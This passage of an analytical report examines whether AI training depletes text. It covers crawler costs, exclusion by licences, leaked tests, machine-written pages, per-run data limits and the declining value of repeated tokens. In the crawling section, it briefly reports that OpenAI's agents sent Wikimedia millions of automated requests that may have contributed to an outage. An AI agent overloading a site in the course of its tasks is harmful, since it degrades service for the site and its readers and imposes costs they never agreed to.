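*How crawlers impact the operations of the Wikimedia projects* (Mueller, Danis and Lavagetto, 2025) reports that bots accounted for about 35% of page views at Wikimedia, the foundation that runs Wikipedia, but at least 65% of its most expensive traffic. Per page view, a bot therefore causes roughly 3.4 times as much expensive traffic as a human reader. The difference comes from caching. Wikimedia keeps copies of recently requested pages in data centres close to its readers, and these centres can supply the popular pages that people mostly want. Crawlers work through everything, including pages that nobody has opened for months, so more of their requests have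 to travel to the main data centre.

Bots also use up the spare capacity that a site needs for busy days. When Jimmy Carter died in December 2024, many people watched a 90-minute video of his 1980 debate with Ronald Reagan. Wikimedia's network traffic doubled, a few of its connections filled up, and for about an hour some readers waited longer for pages. Wikimedia had the equipment for such a surge, but the everyday load had grown. By spring 2025, downloads of images and other media took 50% more bandwidth than in January 2024, mostly because of bots gathering pictures for AI models.

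Smaller sites bear the cost of crawling directly. Eric Holscher of Read the Docs, which hosts software documentation, said that a single crawler downloaded 73 terabytes from the site in one month and ran up $5,000 in bandwidth charges (quoted in Willison 2024). More recently, Wikimedia complained that OpenAI's agents had sent it millions of automated requests. Novaknown's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Ran up a Bill* (2026) says these may have contributed to an outage in May, when half of the outside queries to Wikimedia's database of facts timed out. The requests were probably not a crawl for training text, because some of the agents left notes about tasks they were working on, according to InternetUA's *Wikimedia звинуватила AI-агентів OpenAI у мільйонах запитів до своїх платформ* (2026).

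In all these cases the site loses capacity or money, but its articles are unchanged. Much of the load is avoidable. One Wikipedia editor replied to Mueller and colleagues that anyone can download Wikipedia's whole text in bulk, which strains the servers far less than millions of page requests. The editor added that no such download exists for its images. Mueller answered that crawlers still fetch material that is available in bulk, probably because developers prefer one tool that works on every site. A shared archive like Common Crawl also reduces the load, since labs that use it don't have to send their own crawlers.

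Congestion caused by crawlers is temporary, but its consequences may last. Website owners who face higher bills have a reason to block crawlers altogether. Fines Schlumberger (2026), in *L’enclosure des communs numériques sous la pression de l’IA*, sees demand from generative AI pushing free encyclopedias, web archives and open research collections towards enclosure, the fencing-off of something that was open to all.

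### Licences and blocked crawlers

Owners would have a reason to restrict access even if crawling cost them nothing. Writing an article is expensive and copying it is nearly free, so a price that covers only the copying doesn't cover any of the writing. Romer showed that a firm in this position loses money unless it charges more, which it can do only by excluding people who don't pay.

A simple model by Jones and Tonetti shows how exclusion differs from rivalry. Each of N firms generates an amount Y of data, and the amount it can put to use is

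D = [αx + (1 − α)x̃N] × Y

Here x is the share of its own data that a firm may use, x̃ is the share of other firms' data that it may use, and α is the weight of its own data in the mix. If data were rival, the shares of a dataset used by different firms could add up to no more than 1. Because data is non-rival, x̃ can equal 1 for every firm at once. With ten firms, α = 0.5 and x = 1, each firm has 0.5Y if nobody shares and 5.5Y if everybody does, eleven times as much. Without sharing, the other firms' data still exists, but the firm can't use it.

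Interconnects' *We aren’t running out of training data* applies this point to language models and argues that *open* training data is what is running out. Google and OpenAI can afford licences from sites such as Reddit, while smaller developers such as Cohere and Mistral may struggle to. An exclusive licence would shut out everyone except the buyer, but Reddit has sold access to both Google and OpenAI. It could do so because text, unlike oil, can still be sold after the first buyer has received it.

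Closing a site doesn't withdraw the copies that people have already made. Reddit makes up 3.4% of Dolma, and anyone who holds that collection can still read those posts, whatever Reddit's current terms say about new crawls. Interconnects estimated that such sites would need years of new posts before the closed part matched the part that was once open. A new lab can therefore have less text to work with than an older one, purely because it arrived later. This disadvantage comes from the site owners' rules, and the new lab would be shut out even if the older lab had never trained on the posts.

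### Tests that models have seen

A test set is a set of questions with known answers that researchers use to measure a model. It works only if the model hasn't seen the answers. Suppose a model can solve 60 of 100 questions without having seen the answers, and 20 of the questions, chosen at random, appeared in its training text with their answers. On average it would have failed 8 of those 20. If it has memorised them, it scores 68, and the extra 8 points don't measure how well it would do on new questions.

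Hoffmann and colleagues had this problem with Chinchilla. It was trained on far more text than Gopher, so its training data was more likely to include passages from the tests. They warned that this might inflate Chinchilla's scores on tests of predicting text, and gave more weight to exams where they thought leaks were less of a concern.

The best counterexample to the argument from non-rivalry is that training a model on test questions spoils the test, but it does so only for that model. A lab that keeps the questions out of its own dataset can still use them to measure its model, however many other models have memorised them. Keeping them out becomes harder as people post the questions and answers around the web, but that is an effect of publication rather than training. The questions also remain as useful as before as training text.

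### Machine-written pages

Since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, people have filled a growing part of the web with text from language models. Toohey calls this a problem of the AI companies' own making, and it is why ISBNdb advertises books from before 2022. Many developers fear "model collapse", in which models get worse by training on the output of earlier models. All the human text remains on the web, but it is difficult to pick out. Talking Points Memo compares model collapse to suffocating in a sealed room, but training does not use up text the way breathing uses up oxygen.

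Filtering out machine-written pages gets harder as their share grows. Suppose a filter removes 95% of machine-written pages and wrongly discards 5% of human ones. If half of all pages are machine-written, 95% of the pages that pass the filter are human. If nine in ten are machine-written, only 68% are, even though the filter keeps the same share of human pages in both cases. A developer can bring that figure back up with a stricter filter, but it would throw away more human text.

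Researchers disagree about how much mixing machine-written text with human text harms a model. Gwern argues that the research on model collapse doesn't apply to real training, because no developer throws away all human text and trains only on random output. Machine-written text can contain information that a new model couldn't get elsewhere. If a person generates 1,024 versions of a paragraph and publishes the best, the choice adds at most 10 bits of human judgement. Someone may also have used a model to write about private documents that no crawler will reach. But Gwern accepts that a random output nobody selected may be useless to a later model.

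Archives limit the damage. Common Crawl holds snapshots from before 2022, and new filler cannot get into those. The web is getting worse as a source of recent human text, but the older text stays clean for anyone who has a copy.

AI may also slow the growth of the stock of public text. FlowingData (2025) quotes Marshall Miller of the Wikimedia Foundation, who said human visits to Wikipedia had fallen by roughly 8% in a year. Miller blamed social media and generative AI, particularly search engines that answer questions directly. Fewer readers could mean fewer people writing articles. However, AI's share of the drop comes from people using finished models, and would continue even if labs stopped training new ones.

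### Which losses reach a later run

| Case | Loss | Property | Effect on a later run's text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Book cut up for scanning | one paper copy | rivalry of the paper; depletion if it was the last copy | none if other copies are available |
| Heavy crawling | server capacity, for a time | rivalry under congestion | delay, and more blocking later |
| Licence or block | access | excludability | less text for labs without permission |
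| Leaked test | a fair measurement of that model | degradation of the test | none |
| Machine-written pages | ease of finding human text | degradation of the web as a source | recent text is poorer or takes more filtering |

Exclusion is probably the biggest problem for a later run, because it can remove whole sites at once and most affects labs that have no old copies. Degradation comes next and mainly affects text from after 2022. Depletion happens only to books whose last physical copy is destroyed and whose scan is then lost or deleted. A lab that has permission to use the text and a clean copy from before 2022 can get as much from it as the first lab did.

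## Why the limit applies to each run and not to the industry's total

Training doesn't use up text, so the tokens that all labs together have trained on can add up to more than all the text in existence. Subtracting the oil that every company has pumped from a field's original supply gives the amount left, but the same calculation for text gives an alarming figure that doesn't measure how much text remains.

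### Adding up a dozen models

The table below shows the calculation for twelve models from 2025 and 2026. The figures for the Gemma, Qwen, Kimi, GLM and Nemotron models come from Tramel's list of open-weight releases. The rest come from the developers' reports, including *LongCat-Flash Technical Report* (2025), Meituan's *LongCat-2.0*, Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* and *Motif 3*.

| Model | Developer | Tokens processed (trillions) | Running total (trillions) |
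|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | Google | 14 | 14 |
| Qwen3 235B | Alibaba | 36 | 50 |
| Kimi K2 | Moonshot | 15.5 | 65.5 |
| GLM-4.5 | Zhipu AI | 23 | 88.5 |
| LongCat-Flash | Meituan | over 20 | 108.5 |
| Trinity Large | Arcee | 17 | 125.5 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | NVIDIA | 25 | 150.5 |
| GLM-5 | Zhipu AI | 28.5 | 179 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | DeepSeek | 33 | 212 |
| MAI-Thinking-1 | Microsoft | 30 | 242 |
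| LongCat-2.0 | Meituan | over 35 | 277 |
| Motif 3 | Motif Technologies | 12.5 | 289.5 |

Villalobos and colleagues estimate that Common Crawl holds about 130 trillion tokens, with a 95% interval of 100 to 260 trillion. The twelve models' token counts add up to more than twice the central estimate, and almost to the 300 trillion tokens that Epoch AI gives for the whole effective stock. If training used text up, Common Crawl would have run out partway through the training of Nemotron 3 Nano, leaving none for the next five models.

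Much of the sum consists of the same pages counted more than once. Of the 25 trillion tokens that NVIDIA used for Nemotron 3 Nano, only a little over 3 trillion were new since its previous generation of models. Shared collections also inflate the sum. *Very Large-Scale Multilingual Resources for LLMs and MT* (Oepen, Arefyev and colleagues, 2026) describes an open collection of 30 trillion tokens of web text in almost 200 languages. If five labs each train on it once, the industry's total rises by 150 trillion tokens, more than the estimate for Common Crawl, but the collection still holds only 30 trillion. A company can also raise the total by releasing one model in more sizes. Tramel lists six Qwen3 models, all trained on the same 36 trillion tokens, which together would add 216 trillion to the sum.

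The industry's total also adds together tokens that represent different amounts of text, because models use different tokenizers. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) compared five tokenizers on the same text samples. Their token counts differed by about 4% on English, but on Korean the Trinity tokenizer produced 37% more tokens than OpenAI's. Some of the counts in the total also include repeated text, and some include machine-written text that was never part of the public human stock.

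Even if someone fixed all of this by using one tokenizer, excluding repeats and counting each page once however many labs had used it, the total would be the amount of text that at least one model has been trained on. The next lab can still use all of that text, so the total doesn't measure how much text is available to it.

Unlike text, compute should be added up across training runs, because compute that one lab is using is unavailable to others. By the 6ND rule, LongCat-2.0 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro each used about 10²⁵ operations, so together they used about 2 × 10²⁵.

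### The largest single dataset

The stock should be compared with the largest dataset that any one run has used. Langlais and colleagues put the training data of documented 2025 models at 14 to 36 trillion tokens, with Qwen3 using the most. The text datasets of 2026 are hardly bigger. Meituan reports more than 35 trillion tokens for LongCat-2.0, and Microsoft AI used 30 trillion in its main training phase and another 3.55 trillion in a later one. Qwen3's 36 trillion is about 9% of an effective stock of 400 trillion.

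Two models have larger totals, but both also learned from images. Meta used about 40 trillion tokens for Llama 4 Scout in April 2025. In June 2026 the Chinese developer MiniMax announced M3 and wrote that it could now scale its training data to "the order of 100 trillion tokens". Kili Technology, which sells data-labelling services, reports that the figure on MiniMax's model page is above 100 trillion.

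M3's announced dataset is almost three times the size of Qwen3's, but it is unclear how much of the increase is text. NVIDIA describes the data as text, images and video, mixed from the first step of training, and MiniMax gave the total without a breakdown. If every token were text, M3 would have reached a quarter of the effective stock. It would also have processed about as many tokens as the middle estimate of usable text, so MiniMax would have had to collect nearly every good page on the web or train on some of them more than once. More likely, images and video make up a large share of the tokens. MiniMax credits the growth to documents in which text and images alternate.

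The Microsoft model is evidence that filters and computing budgets, more than any shortage of pages, currently keep text datasets near 30 trillion tokens. Willison (2026) quotes the technical report, which says the company crawled and parsed about 1.2 trillion pages to build its web collection. At the web's average of some 2,000 tokens a page, that would be 2,400 trillion raw tokens, more than four times the central estimate for the entire indexed web, so many of the pages must be near-copies of one another. Microsoft's final dataset was only about 1% of that raw total, even with books, code and academic papers included. Its size was ordinary, although the crawl was far larger than most labs can draw on.

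### Which runs meet the limit

Whether a run reaches the limit depends on its own compute and on how its developer splits that compute between parameters and text. The first column of token counts below is for 20 tokens per parameter, calculated with the formula D = √(20C/6). The second column is for 100 tokens per parameter.

| Compute (operations) | Tokens at 20 per parameter | Share of 400 trillion | Tokens at 100 per parameter | Share of 400 trillion |
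|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10²⁵ | 13 trillion | 3% | 29 trillion | 7% |
| 5 × 10²⁶ | 41 trillion | 10% | 91 trillion | 23% |
| 5 × 10²⁷ | 129 trillion | 32% | 289 trillion | 72% |
| 5 × 10²⁸ | 408 trillion | 102% | 913 trillion | 228% |

At 20 tokens per parameter, only the run of 5 × 10²⁸ operations needs the whole effective stock. The run one row up needs 129 trillion tokens, which is well below the stock but probably means training on some pages twice. Smaller runs need far less. A university group with 10²² operations needs about 180 billion tokens, and Common Crawl holds about 700 times that many.

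The formula does not depend on what other labs do. If ten companies each carry out a run of 5 × 10²⁸ operations, each needs 408 trillion tokens, and all ten can use the same text, for an industry total of about 4,000 trillion tokens processed. If they instead had to divide the text equally, each would get about 40 trillion tokens and reach the limit at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, a hundredth of the compute. Assuming that companies use up a shared supply of text therefore makes the shortage look far closer than it is.

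More tokens per parameter bring the limit nearer. Turning the formula around, a run with r tokens per parameter reaches D tokens at

C = 6D²/r

A run with 400 tokens per active parameter would use 400 trillion tokens at 2.4 × 10²⁷ operations, a twentieth of the compute required at 20 tokens per parameter. Microsoft's main run used 30 trillion tokens and 34.7 billion active parameters, a ratio of about 865. At that ratio, a developer would reach the limit at 1.1 × 10²⁷ operations, about a fortieth of the compute in the standard forecast.

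Developers usually choose a high ratio of tokens to parameters to get a small model that is cheap to run. But Microsoft AI treats 100 to 200 tokens per active parameter as close to optimal for its mixture-of-experts design. If that holds for such models in general, even a developer who only wants the lowest loss for a given training budget would reach the limit with a fifth to a tenth of the compute that the forecast assumes. At recent growth rates, that is a year to a year and a half sooner. However, Microsoft gives the range as a working figure for its small-scale experiments, and nobody has shown that it still holds at 10²⁷ operations.

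A small model can also reach the limit if its developer trains it on far more text than is compute-optimal. Langlais and colleagues note that Alibaba trained its 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 3,000 times the compute-optimal amount. Training a model of that size on the full 400 trillion tokens would take only about 1.4 × 10²⁴ operations, a seventh of what DeepSeek used for V4-Pro. The published reports so far describe no such run, presumably because so small a model would gain little from the extra text.

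### What counts as one run

So far, this report has used "run" to mean training that starts from random parameters. Many released models start from already trained parameters, so the limit shouldn't be applied to their latest stage of training alone.

Moonshot made Kimi K2.5 by training Kimi K2, which had already processed 15.5 trillion tokens, on about 15 trillion more tokens of mixed text and images. Tramel's table lists a total of 30.5 trillion for K2.5. That total is the right number to compare with the stock, because any page from K2's dataset that appears again in the second stage is a repeat. Counting only the second stage would leave out about half of the tokens K2.5 was trained on.

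Earlier training can carry over even when developers make large changes to a model. The Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi trained a Falcon 3 model with 7 billion parameters on 14 trillion tokens, enlarged it to 10 billion parameters and trained it on 2 trillion more. The larger model's training comes to 200 tokens per parameter if only the last stage is counted, but 1,600 if both are. *Ling and Ring 2.6 Technical Report* (Li, 2026) describes another case, in which the developers moved an existing base model to a new architecture "instead of training from scratch". Even a run that appears to start from scratch may build on a brief period of earlier training. The LongCat-Flash team used model-growth initialization, in which developers first train a smaller model and then build the large model's starting parameters from it.

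We should therefore add up the tokens used to train a model and its later updates, but not those used to train unrelated models. For example, a company might train a model on 36 trillion tokens and update it every year with another 30 trillion. If about 100 trillion tokens of usable text exist, the third update has to include some text the model has already trained on, even though each update uses only about 30% of the stock. The company could start again from random parameters, and all the text would be new to that model. But it would have to pay for the whole computation again, and the new model would be limited to the same stock of text.

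Distillation, in which a developer trains a student model on the output of a teacher model, makes the boundary of a run harder to draw. The output is sometimes ordinary text and sometimes the probability the teacher gives to every possible next token. These probabilities carry more information than a page, which shows only one continuation. After "she called the", for example, a teacher might put 60% on "doctor", 20% on "police" and 5% on "landlord", proportions it learned from thousands of pages that may not be in the student's training data.

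When a model trains on another model's output, its token count leaves out some of the text it learned from indirectly. For example, NVIDIA's training data for Nemotron 3 Nano includes about 2.1 trillion tokens of web pages that one of Alibaba's Qwen3 models rewrote, so Nemotron probably picked up a little of what Qwen3 had learned from its own 36 trillion tokens. No one knows how much, and there is no agreed way to convert it into tokens.

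Microsoft AI tried to keep its run free of such inheritance. It used no text from language models in pretraining, tried to filter machine-written pages out of its crawl, and did not distill from other companies' models. The company says capabilities should be "learned, not inherited" because, in its view, imitation is faster but produces a model that is less robust and harder to steer. These choices make MAI-Thinking-1 one of the clearest current examples of a single run in the forecast's sense, with one start, one dataset and almost only human text.

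Distilling from a teacher model trained on the public web doesn't raise the limit on public text, because everything the student model learns from the teacher comes from the same stock of text. Distillation does make a difference when the teacher was trained on text that the student's developer can't get, which is often the case with private text.

### Private text in separate hands

Every lab's ceiling for public text is the same as the industry's, but this isn't true for private text, because separate companies control the platforms and accounts that hold it. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that people uploaded between 180 and 500 trillion tokens to the internet in 2024. Of the roughly 3,100 trillion tokens on the whole web, about 2,600 trillion are on these platforms and in these accounts, outside the indexed part.

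Suppose ten companies held equal shares of this closed text and each trained on its own share plus the indexed web. Each would have 260 + 510 = 770 trillion raw tokens, a quarter of the industry's total. That is 1.5 times as much text as the indexed web alone, enough to use about 2.3 times the compute at a fixed ratio of tokens to parameters. A single run on all ten shares plus the indexed web would have six times as much text as the indexed web alone, enough for 37 times the compute.

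These numbers make private text look more useful than it is. Actual holdings are very unequal, much of the material consists of short messages, and privacy law keeps companies from using a good deal of it. But the numbers do show a case where the industry's total is meaningful, because it is the amount one run could use if every owner agreed. The gap between 770 and 3,100 trillion comes from ownership alone, so a licence or a merger could narrow it without anyone writing new text. As it is, companies have reasons not to share their text. Stan (2026) reports in *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips* that WeChat and Douyin, two of the largest platforms in China, don't share their data with outside developers.

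### Languages with less text

The limit also differs by language. Stan cites figures from the survey firm W3Techs that put Chinese at 1.3% of web content and English at 49%. If the effective stock of 400 trillion tokens divides in the same proportions, the limits for models trained in only one language would be as follows.

| Language | Share of the web | Effective stock | Compute at which one run needs all of it |
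|---|---|---|---|
| English | 49% | 196 trillion | 1.2 × 10²⁸ |
| Spanish | 6% | 24 trillion | 1.7 × 10²⁶ |
| Japanese | 5% | 20 trillion | 1.2 × 10²⁶ |
| Chinese | 1.3% | 5 trillion | 8 × 10²⁴ |

The amount of text a run needs grows with the square root of its compute, so a language with less text supports disproportionately less compute. English has about 38 times as much text as Chinese and can support about 1,400 times as much compute. DeepSeek spent more than 8 × 10²⁴ operations on V4-Pro. A run of that size trained only on Chinese would already have needed more public text than the language has, a point that forecasters expect runs using all languages to reach around 2028.

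The shares are rough. W3Techs counts websites rather than words, and a tokenizer that handles a language poorly makes that language's stock look bigger than it is. Langlais and colleagues found much less material even in French, a fairly well-supplied language. They also cite an audit of multilingual datasets in which many contained less than 50% usable text and 15 contained none. For small languages, the true ceiling may be well below what their share of the web suggests.

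No leading lab trains in one language. Alibaba used 119 languages and dialects for Qwen3, and a Chinese company can use English web text as easily as an American one. Based on the shares above, open Chinese text could have supplied at most about a seventh of Qwen3's 36 trillion tokens, even allowing for repeats. A model trained on such a mixture can learn chemistry from English pages and explain it in Chinese, but it does less well on subjects that people write about mainly in Chinese, such as local law, regional history or how a provincial hospital keeps its records.

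Training didn't cause the shortage that Stan's article describes as China "running out" of this text. Much of what people write in Chinese goes into apps rather than onto open web pages, so private text is again part of the reason for the language's low ceiling. In June 2026 China's National Data Administration announced a plan to build checked training datasets by 2028 for fields including manufacturing, healthcare and finance. If every Chinese lab may use these datasets, each one will raise the ceiling for all the labs. Publishers are meanwhile adding bans on AI training to their terms, which lowers the ceiling.

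### What a common ceiling does to competition

Unlike companies that share an oil field, labs that share a stock of text have no reason to use it before the others do. The only risk of waiting is that site owners may restrict access to their pages in the meantime.

A shared ceiling on public text also helps labs that are behind. While compute is growing and text is plentiful, the leader can always train on more text than its followers. With 5 × 10²⁸ operations and 20 tokens per parameter, it would use 408 trillion tokens, while a lab with a tenth of the compute would use 129 trillion. By the corrected scaling law, limited text would add 0.009 to the leader's loss and 0.014 to the follower's. Once the leader has reached the ceiling, it can't widen this gap with more public text. If the follower's compute grows four- to fivefold a year, it can train on as much text as the leader about a year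 and a half later, and this part of the leader's advantage disappears.

In practice, labs start with different amounts of text. A newcomer that relies on Common Crawl has about a quarter as much raw text as the indexed web, which supports about a fifteenth of the compute at a fixed ratio of tokens to parameters. Building a crawl like Microsoft's takes money, time and the consent of a growing number of websites. Open collections help most with this problem. The one from Oepen and colleagues has 30 trillion tokens, nearly as many as the datasets behind the leading open models, and a small lab can use it without running a crawler.

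Labs that reach the limit can still compete on model size, on how much their models learn from each token, and on text that others can't get. Private text becomes more valuable as public text stops setting labs apart, which strengthens the case for exclusive deals. Governments have begun to take a similar view. Stan quotes Yu Xiaohui, who heads a Chinese state research institute, as saying that AI competition is now also about "high-quality data supply systems".

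## What a repeated token is worth

A model learns less from a page each time it trains on it again. In that one sense, a training run uses up text for that model, but the text remains intact for others.

A model learns less from repeated passes over the same text for two reasons. First, the size of each correction in training depends on the model's error, so a passage it already predicts well barely changes its parameters. Second, later passes mostly add details such as typing errors and phone numbers, which help the model predict only the page they came from, unlike grammar and common facts. If a run goes on long enough, loss on unseen text starts to rise while loss on the training text keeps falling, which is known as overfitting.

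### Four epochs at little cost

The usual rule of thumb, that training on the same text for four epochs works nearly as well as training on new text, comes from Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*. They trained more than 400 models, with 10 million to 9 billion parameters, on up to 900 billion tokens and for as many as 1,500 epochs. In one set of experiments, they fixed model size and compute and varied how much of the text was new. A model with 8.7 billion parameters trained for four epochs on 44 billion tokens ended with a loss only 0.5% higher than one trained for a single epoch on 178 billion unique tokens. A smaller model's scores on 19 language tasks did not drop significantly with up to about four epochs.

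At this size, even a lot of fresh text changes the loss only a little, so a gap of 0.5% is larger than it sounds. The paper's scaling law predicts that a single pass over the 44 billion tokens would have left the loss about 4.6% higher than training on 178 billion fresh tokens did. The three repeats therefore gave roughly nine-tenths of the reduction in loss that fresh text would have.

### Rereading 100 trillion tokens

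To turn these results into a formula, Muennighoff and colleagues assumed that every pass is worth a fixed fraction δ less than the pass before. With U unique tokens and R repeats, the total value in fresh tokens is then

D′ = U + (1 − δ)U + (1 − δ)²U + … + (1 − δ)^R U

When δ is small, this sum is close to

D′ = U + U·R∗(1 − e^(−R/R∗))

where R∗ = (1 − δ)/δ. A fit to 182 runs gave an R∗ of about 15.4, so each pass is worth about 6% less than the previous one. R counts repeats only, so four epochs means R = 3. As R grows, D′ approaches U(1 + R∗), and no number of epochs can take it higher.

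The table applies the formula to 100 trillion unique tokens, about the middle of the estimates for usable text on the web, with R∗ rounded to 15.

| Epochs | Tokens processed (trillions) | Worth in fresh tokens (trillions) | Compute for one more fresh-equivalent token (fresh text = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 200 | 197 | 1.1 |
| 4 | 400 | 372 | 1.2 |
| 8 | 800 | 659 | 1.6 |
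| 16 | 1,600 | 1,048 | 2.7 |
| 32 | 3,200 | 1,410 | 7.9 |
| 64 | 6,400 | 1,578 | 67 |
| no limit | no limit | 1,600 | no limit |

After R repeats, one more repeated token is worth e^(−R/R∗) of a fresh one but takes just as much compute to process. The last column shows how many repeated tokens a developer has to process at that point to get the benefit of one fresh token. This number is e^(R/R∗), which is 1.2 after three repeats and 2.7 after 15.

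Four epochs over 100 trillion tokens are worth 372 trillion fresh tokens, which is within the 300 to 400 trillion that forecasters give for the effective stock. Using the full stock therefore means making about four passes over every good page on the web. A developer can keep going, but matching the benefit of one more fresh token would then take about 1.22 repeated tokens, and that number rises with further repetition. To double the effective amount to 744 trillion, a run would have to process about 940 trillion tokens, and by then it would take 1.75 repeated tokens to match a fresh one.

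The ceiling of 1,600 trillion is much less certain than the value for four epochs. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, got an R∗ of 7.75 when they fitted the same formula to their own runs and 23.8 when they fitted it to runs published by Muennighoff and colleagues. With R∗ between these values, four epochs over 100 trillion tokens are worth 349 to 382 trillion, sixteen epochs are worth 763 to 1,213 trillion, and the ceiling is 875 to 2,480 trillion.

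The 2023 paper also gives an even higher estimate. The original sum, fitted directly instead of through the exponential approximation, matched the runs slightly better. In that fit, the value of a repeated token declines by only about 1% per pass, for a ceiling of 96 times the unique text. Under this fit, more of the damage comes from models that are too large for their data.

The formula that Muennighoff and colleagues used allows the benefit of repetition to shrink to zero but never to become negative. In some of their runs, including one of 44 epochs, the loss began to rise partway through, so they removed the outliers they could identify before fitting the formula.

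### Measuring the value of a repeat

In *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, Chai and Xiong (2026) measured the value of repeated tokens without assuming a formula for it. They trained models of five sizes, from 23 to 361 million parameters, on increasing amounts of fresh text and plotted loss against the amount of text for each size. They then trained the same models on repeated text and used the curves to find how much fresh text would have given the same loss. Suppose a run reads 10 billion tokens four times and reaches the loss that 31 billion fresh tokens would have given. The first pass accounts for 10 billion of those, so the 30 billion repeated tokens were worth 21 billion fresh ones, or 0.7 each on average.

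By this measure, a token in the second epoch was worth 0.87 to 1.02 of a fresh one. Later epochs lost value much faster than the 2023 formula implies. The average repeated token fell to half the value of a fresh one after about

2.7(D/N)^0.24

epochs, where D is all tokens processed, including repeats. That comes to 5.5 epochs at 20 tokens per parameter and 10.6 at 300. With R∗ at 15, the 2023 formula doesn't reach the same point until about 25 epochs.

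Chai and Xiong can still account for the finding that four epochs cost little. They compared each repeated run with a run of equal length on fresh text and found that the extra loss depended almost entirely on one quantity,

z = (epochs − 1) × N/U

which is the number of extra epochs divided by the unique tokens per parameter. The extra loss was about 0.02 × z^1.07 bits per byte, a measure of loss that doesn't depend on the tokenizer. A run with 20 tokens per parameter and four epochs has five unique tokens per parameter, so z is 0.6 and the extra loss is about 0.01, on losses of around 1.

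Training for four epochs can therefore reach almost the same loss as training on fresh text, even though repeated tokens are worth well under a fresh token each. In further runs on a billion unique tokens, the average repeated token over four epochs was worth 0.81 of a fresh token for a model with 59 million parameters and 0.59 for one with a billion. This makes little difference to the loss because fresh text wouldn't have lowered it much either.

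### When more passes do harm

With the text fixed at a billion tokens, Chai and Xiong also looked for the number of epochs that gave the lowest loss.

| Parameters | Best number of epochs |
|---|---|
| 127 million | 15.3 |
| 252 million | 7.9 |
| 511 million | 5.8 |
| 1 billion | 4.1 |
| 2 billion | 3.6 |

Beyond these points, more training made the models worse. The two largest models had a higher loss after 32 epochs than after one. A larger model has more room to store the details of individual pages, so it overfits sooner. In the smallest models, with 14 to 59 million parameters, loss did not clearly rise even after 64 epochs. Yang, Miao and Bordelon (2026), in *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining*, saw the same pattern on 10 to 100 million tokens. Loss was lowest after 9 to 14 epochs, and larger models reached that minimum earlier.

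Larger models don't always need fewer epochs, though. When Chai and Xiong gave every model 2.5 unique tokens per parameter, the best number of epochs stayed close to four from 23 million to 1.2 billion parameters. A developer who already has every usable page can't add text this way, so each larger model has fewer unique tokens per parameter and should be trained for fewer epochs.

The effect is stronger in mixtures of experts, which use only part of their parameters for each token. Jha, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity*, compared these models with dense ones that used the same number of parameters per token. At 80 million active parameters, the dense models could be trained on the same data for about eight passes with little damage, while the mixtures began to get worse at four. The mixtures did better than the dense models on fresh text but worse after 32 passes.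 The damage rose with the total number of parameters, including those not used for a given token. Jha and colleagues think this is because the part of the network that assigns tokens to experts settles early in training, so each expert keeps training on the same small share of the text.

How much repetition current models might tolerate depends heavily on whether inactive parameters count. By Chai and Xiong's formula, which they fitted to dense models, repeated tokens would lose half their value for DeepSeek-V4-Pro after about 13 epochs if only active parameters count, and after five to six if all parameters do. If Jha and colleagues' results hold for a model that large, the lower estimate is the better guide.

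### Larger models, fewer epochs

Lovelace and colleagues wrote the harm from overfitting into the scaling law itself. They count every repeated token as if it were fresh and then add a separate penalty:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β + P × R × N/U

The penalty grows with the number of repeats and with model size, and shrinks as unique text increases. P was fitted to runs with up to a billion parameters, 6 billion unique tokens and 16 epochs. With this one extra constant, the law explained 95% of the variation among multi-epoch runs, compared with 58% for the 2023 formula. In a more flexible version, the penalty rises with roughly the 1.7th power of the number of repeats, so each extra epoch adds a larger penalty than the one before.

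They then tested how well the law guides decisions. Given 500 million unique tokens and 2 × 10¹⁹ operations, they trained the three combinations of model size and epochs that the laws recommended.

| Law | Parameters | Epochs | Final loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats count as fresh text | 700 million | 10 | 3.02 |
| Muennighoff and colleagues | 950 million | 7 | 2.96 |
| Lovelace and colleagues | 2.2 billion | 3 | 2.88 |

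The largest model with the fewest epochs performed best in this comparison and in the two others. Muennighoff and colleagues had advised the opposite in 2023, recommending that most additional compute go to more epochs. Lovelace and colleagues traced the conflict to the constants in the earlier paper's basic scaling law, which came from someone else's training runs. Those constants explained only 71% of the variation among the paper's own single-epoch runs, which involve no repetition. New constants fitted to those runs explained 99%, and they make larger models the better choice under the 2023 formula too. The correction is convincing because it uses the original data and formula.

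The advice is based only on the cost of training, so a company with many users may still prefer a smaller model, which is cheaper to run, even if some passes over the text are wasted. Developers can reduce the penalty for repetition through regularization, which discourages a model from fitting its training text too closely. Xu and colleagues estimated that one such method, which hides random parts of the input, helped about as much as having 1.3 times as much unique text.

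### A dispute about text per parameter

Chai and Xiong found that repeated tokens stay useful longer when a run has more tokens per parameter. Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis found the reverse in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026). The disagreement matters because developers now routinely train on hundreds of tokens per parameter.

Qin and colleagues trained models with 14 to 600 million parameters on 30 million to 30 billion fresh tokens, plus repeats. They kept the 2023 formula but let R∗ vary from run to run:

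R∗ = k × (D/N)^−0.42 × N^−0.41

Here D counts only fresh tokens, and k is a constant. Both exponents are negative, so repeats lose value as text per parameter grows and as models grow. The exponents are also nearly equal, so N almost cancels out, and R∗ falls as the dataset grows, largely regardless of model size.

In *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More*, Yan, Wen and colleagues (2025) trained a 0.3-billion-parameter model for 100 epochs on datasets of 0.2 to 2 billion tokens. The larger the dataset, the more epochs the model could complete before repeated text became clearly less useful than fresh text. They also proved, for a much simpler kind of model, that the number of useful epochs grows with the logarithm of the dataset's size. Since the language model stayed the same size, more text meant more tokens per parameter, so the training result supports Chai and Xiong.

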